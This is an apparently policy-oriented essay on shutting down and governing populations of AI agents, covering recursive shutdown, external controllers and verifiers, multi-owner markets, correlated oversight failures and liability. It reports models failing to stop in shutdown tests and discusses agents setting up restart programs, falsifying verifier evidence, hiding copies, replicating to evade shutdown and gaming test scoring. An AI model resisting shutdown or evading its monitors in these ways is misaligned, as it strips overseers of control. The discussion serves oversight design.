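Stopping one agent may leave much of its work running. The agent may have delegated tasks to others, scheduled a program for next week or changed instructions that other agents follow. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend *recursive shutdown*, in which an orchestrator relays any stop order to its sub-agents.

Shutting down a population of agents is unreliable if it depends on agents relaying the order. Suppose the order must pass through four handoffs to reach each of 10,000 agents, and each handoff fails 1% of the time. On average, about 390 agents will never receive it, and one failure near the top could leave a whole branch running. Some agents that receive the order may also keep running. In the ShutdownMod tests, models failed to stop between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time, which would leave between 80 and 360 of 10,000 agents running. A network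 without an orchestrator has no obvious place to send the order.

Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes a more thorough procedure that does not rely on the agents. A controller outside their reach keeps a record of everything they start or delegate. When it has to stop them, it cancels running and scheduled work, withdraws their access and disables anything that could restart the work. The order matters because an agent might have set up a program that starts if the agent stops sending it signals, so the controller has to disable that program first.

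A separate verifier then checks whether anything is still running. Lu points out that this can be much easier than understanding the agents' work, just as a guard can check that a laboratory is empty without knowing any chemistry. This is one of the more promising ideas for controlling a superintelligent group, because the verifier would not need to be superintelligent. But such a group might falsify the verifier's evidence or keep a copy on a computer the verifier does not know about. Lu proposes this procedure but does not test it, and it cannot undo what agents have already done to outside systems.

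The owner of a fleet can take a simpler step in an emergency and cut off the computers, network and credentials for every instance at once. This is an advantage of having a single owner, but it only helps if the owner knows something is wrong, and OpenAI did not know during the July attack.

### Where one owner's reach ends

The framework by Reid and colleagues, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, concerns what happens when agents deal with agents from other organisations. It divides such cases by the rules that the agents have in common:

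| | One organisation | Shared rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A company's internal claims system | A marketplace with registered companies | Agents that deal with strangers on the internet |
| Who sets the common rules | The owner | The participants or a platform operator | Nobody, though some may adopt voluntary standards |
| Why one agent would trust another | The owner knows where it came from | The agreement or operator vouches for it | It can verify some claims, or has no reason to |
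| Who can stop the agents | The owner can stop all of them | Each owner can stop its own, and an operator can suspend agents from the platform | Each owner can stop its own, but nobody can stop all of them |

An agent's mistake is harder to undo when it involves someone outside the company. For example, a company authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on computers, then realises during negotiations that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it agrees to pay more than $10,000. The company could cancel the order if the seller were another department, but an outside supplier may already have shipped the computers. The marketplace can reduce this danger by making agents confirm their authority before they commit and by giving both sides time to cancel.

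Shared rules also let participants do things that none could do alone, such as combining their records to trace a failure, testing their agents in a common environment and agreeing on what words like "deadline" mean. But an organisation can unknowingly leave the setting that these rules protect. For example, a company may design its service agent to talk to people and then find that customers are sending their own agents.

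Reid and colleagues advise organisations operating in an open environment to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile. An organisation can limit what its own agents may do and ignore instructions from outside, which protects the organisation but does not control the population of agents.

The framework is most useful for identifying who can act. It does not cover owners who break the agreed rules, which a company in a race might do. It also concerns agents based on current language models. A superintelligence could exploit gaps between organisations more effectively than these agents, so the framework's controls might be necessary but not sufficient.

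### A market as a safeguard

Tomašev and colleagues propose a way to govern agents with many owners by making them work in a controlled market. They combine four layers of protection:

- *Market design* sets the rules under which agents trade and limits their contact with the outside world.
- *Baseline agent safety* requires each agent to meet standards before it can enter, such as resisting malicious instructions and stopping when authorised people tell it to.
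- *Monitoring and oversight* looks for dangerous patterns and gives independent human overseers the authority to intervene.
- *Regulation* adds legal liability, insurance, common standards and international agreements.

The market would use prices to discourage harmful behaviour. For example, if each agent takes 1,000 actions a day, a fee of a tenth of a cent per action costs the owner of one agent $1 a day and the owner of 10,000 agents $10,000 a day. Agents could also deposit a bond that they lose if an independent overseer finds them negligent or malicious. If cheating brings an agent $1,000 and the overseer catches one cheat in five, the bond has to exceed $5,000 for cheating to lose money on average, assuming that the agent keeps the $1,000 even when caught.

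Such incentives work only if the agent or its owner cares about the money. The agents in the July attack were mostly trying to learn how their test would be scored, so a fine might have made little difference to them, though it could have made OpenAI more careful. An unaligned superintelligence might forfeit every bond to gain lasting control.

Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity became dangerous. Stock exchanges use similar mechanisms. The 2010 Flash Crash, which briefly erased roughly $1 trillion from the value of American shares, shows how quickly automated trading can go wrong. But an exchange can stop trading because all the trades pass through it, and a circuit breaker has no effect on agents that exchange messages elsewhere.

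The market is therefore safest when it is isolated from the internet, banks and power grids. But people want agents to affect the outside world, and any connection that allows this could also let the agents escape. Tomašev and colleagues propose that people approve important outputs, though they accept that a capable group of agents could overwhelm or manipulate the approvers.

They also suggest that a population of agents might be easier to govern than one powerful system, because regulators can observe and slow down transactions more easily than they can inspect a system's reasoning. This is plausible if each agent is weak and depends on the market for what it lacks. It is much less plausible if the agents are superintelligent, because each would then also pose the problems of a single powerful system.

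### Would the layers fail together?

Tomašev and colleagues expect the four layers to be robust enough if their failures are "largely uncorrelated". If each layer missed 10% of dangerous events and the failures were independent, all four would miss only one event in 10,000 (0.1⁴).

Suppose four layers of oversight each miss 10% of dangerous events, and in 5% of those events a shared weakness makes all four fail. All four then fail together slightly more than 5% of the time, about 500 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Adding more layers with the same weakness would hardly help.

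The proposed layers share several possible weaknesses. Reputation, bonds, permissions and legal liability all depend on knowing who owns each agent, so a forged identity could weaken the market, the monitoring and the regulation at once. AI systems would judge whether agents had fulfilled their contracts and help monitor the agents. If these systems came from the same few developers as the agents, they might all overlook the same problem. Lu warns that even different supervisors may rely on the same false information, so their agreement does not establish that an action is safe.

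Central institutions are another common weakness. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that a powerful company, or the agents themselves, could capture the infrastructure that enforces the rules. Whoever captured it might be able to switch off several layers or use them against others.

Independent layers would also protect less well against deliberate attacks than against accidents, because an intelligent attacker can keep trying and can study the layers to find an approach that defeats them all.

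The safeguards that failed in the July attack, including the closed environments and the staff's response to the earlier alarm, failed for at least partly different reasons. But one incident cannot show how strongly such failures are correlated.

Overseers could measure whether the layers fail independently by attacking them all at once in a secure environment. If two layers each failed in 10 of 100 attacks, independence would predict about one attack in which both failed. If both failed in eight, assuming independence would underestimate joint failures about eightfold. Tomašev and colleagues propose their layers but don't test them, so independence is still a design goal that can't yet justify confidence in the layers.

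### Populations that nobody can switch off

No market can include every agent. An operator can expel one that breaks the rules, but its owner can keep running it elsewhere.

Stopping a population of agents with many owners requires the owners to cooperate. If 100 owners each have a 95% chance of stopping their agents when asked, and they decide independently, the chance that all 100 stop their agents is about 0.6%. Stopping most of the agents is much more realistic and may be enough to end an overload or slow an attack, but it would not be enough if any remaining group could cause a catastrophe or rebuild the population.

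Open-weight models make the problem harder. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot recall copies already downloaded, and may not know who has them. Governments and cloud companies could still refuse computing power to dangerous users. But if they controlled the computers running 95% of a million instances, the other 50,000 would continue. Reid and colleagues also consider *rogue replication*, in which agents copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown without any owner's permission.

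Organisations can protect important systems even if they cannot stop the agents that approach them. A bank can reject payments from unidentified agents, and a laboratory can require a person to approve dangerous orders. These measures work the same way for open and closed models, but every organisation that controls something dangerous has to adopt them.

#### Is a distributed superintelligence already here?

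The research organisation RAND published an argument in October 2026 that a distributed superintelligence already exists, because millions of models and agents collectively have abilities that no single model has. A central point is that even ordinary intelligence can have large effects in machines, which are fast, cheap to run and easy to copy, and have extraordinary memory. The conclusion is that governments should pay attention to open-weight models and agents as well as to the leading developers.

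These properties are good reasons to expect a large population of agents to be powerful, but they do not establish that it is superintelligent. A group can do things that none of its members can do and still be far from superintelligent. For example, an agent that books flights and another that translates documents can together organise a foreign trip, which a human travel agency can also do.

To establish the stronger claim, RAND would have to show that the agents work together on common problems, because millions of agents that separately answer emails and write code are not one superintelligence. Together, the agents would have to outperform a large, well-organised group of experts with the same time and resources. They would have to do so in nearly every field, with people contributing little beyond the choice of problem. If people contributed more, the result might show what people can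 do with AI rather than what the AI collective can do.

OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem comes closer to this standard than ordinary use of agents. But it came from one company's coordinated agents and concerns one field, so it is not evidence about the scattered population RAND describes.

RAND's policy conclusion does not depend on the stronger claim, because open-weight models are already beyond any single owner's control and can cause harm without being superintelligent. If the claim were true, nobody could switch the superintelligence off, so the most urgent questions would be whether the agents had common aims and whether people could keep them from getting the resources they would need to pursue those aims.

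### Who is liable when no single agent caused the harm

Responsibility for harm is relatively simple to assign when a group of agents has one owner. Tomašev and colleagues compare such groups to companies, which the law can hold liable as a whole without deciding which employee was at fault. If a company runs all 10,000 agents, a victim could seek compensation from the company without identifying which agent was at fault.

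Liability is much harder to assign when the agents have many owners. Suppose that 200 owners each run 50 agents, and each agent sends a hospital's website ten requests a second. The website receives 100,000 requests a second and fails at 50,000. If a court asks whether the website would still have failed without a particular owner's agents, it will find that no owner caused the failure, because the other 199 owners' agents would have overloaded the website anyway. If the court instead divides $1 million in damages equally, each owner owes $5,000, which may be less than the cost of suing them.

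The law could instead allow the hospital to recover the full amount from any one owner, who would then have to recover the others' shares from them. That would protect the hospital but could ruin an owner who contributed half a per cent of the traffic. The law could also make the platform operator responsible. The operator may be the only party that can see the combined traffic and slow it down, and it could charge owners for insurance. This seems the best option where an operator exists, but in an open environment there may be none.

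Reid and colleagues recommend assigning responsibility to particular roles in advance, so that accountability does not depend on finding a decisive agent afterwards. This works within one organisation and can work between organisations that sign an agreement, but it does not bind parties that have no such agreement.

The EU's AI Act also divides responsibility, giving different duties to the company that supplies a model, the company that builds a system with it and the organisation that uses the system. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents make it harder for each of these organisations to know what the others know, and that requiring providers to disclose information does not solve this. Most of the Act's duties apply only to uses it classifies as high-risk, and many agents may fall outside those uses. The EU has delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending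 on the system.

Insurance could make owners more careful before anything goes wrong. Insurers could charge more for agents with broad permissions and refuse to cover those that can't be shut down reliably, and a market could admit only insured agents. But insurers need data to set prices. Reid and colleagues report that companies rarely publish failures they discover internally, and a rare catastrophe would be especially hard to price.

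Liability also does little to deter an owner who could not pay for the damage. A company worth $1 billion loses at most $1 billion, whether its agents cause $2 billion of damage or $2 trillion. If the damage were a permanent loss of human control, there might be no court left to order anyone to pay.
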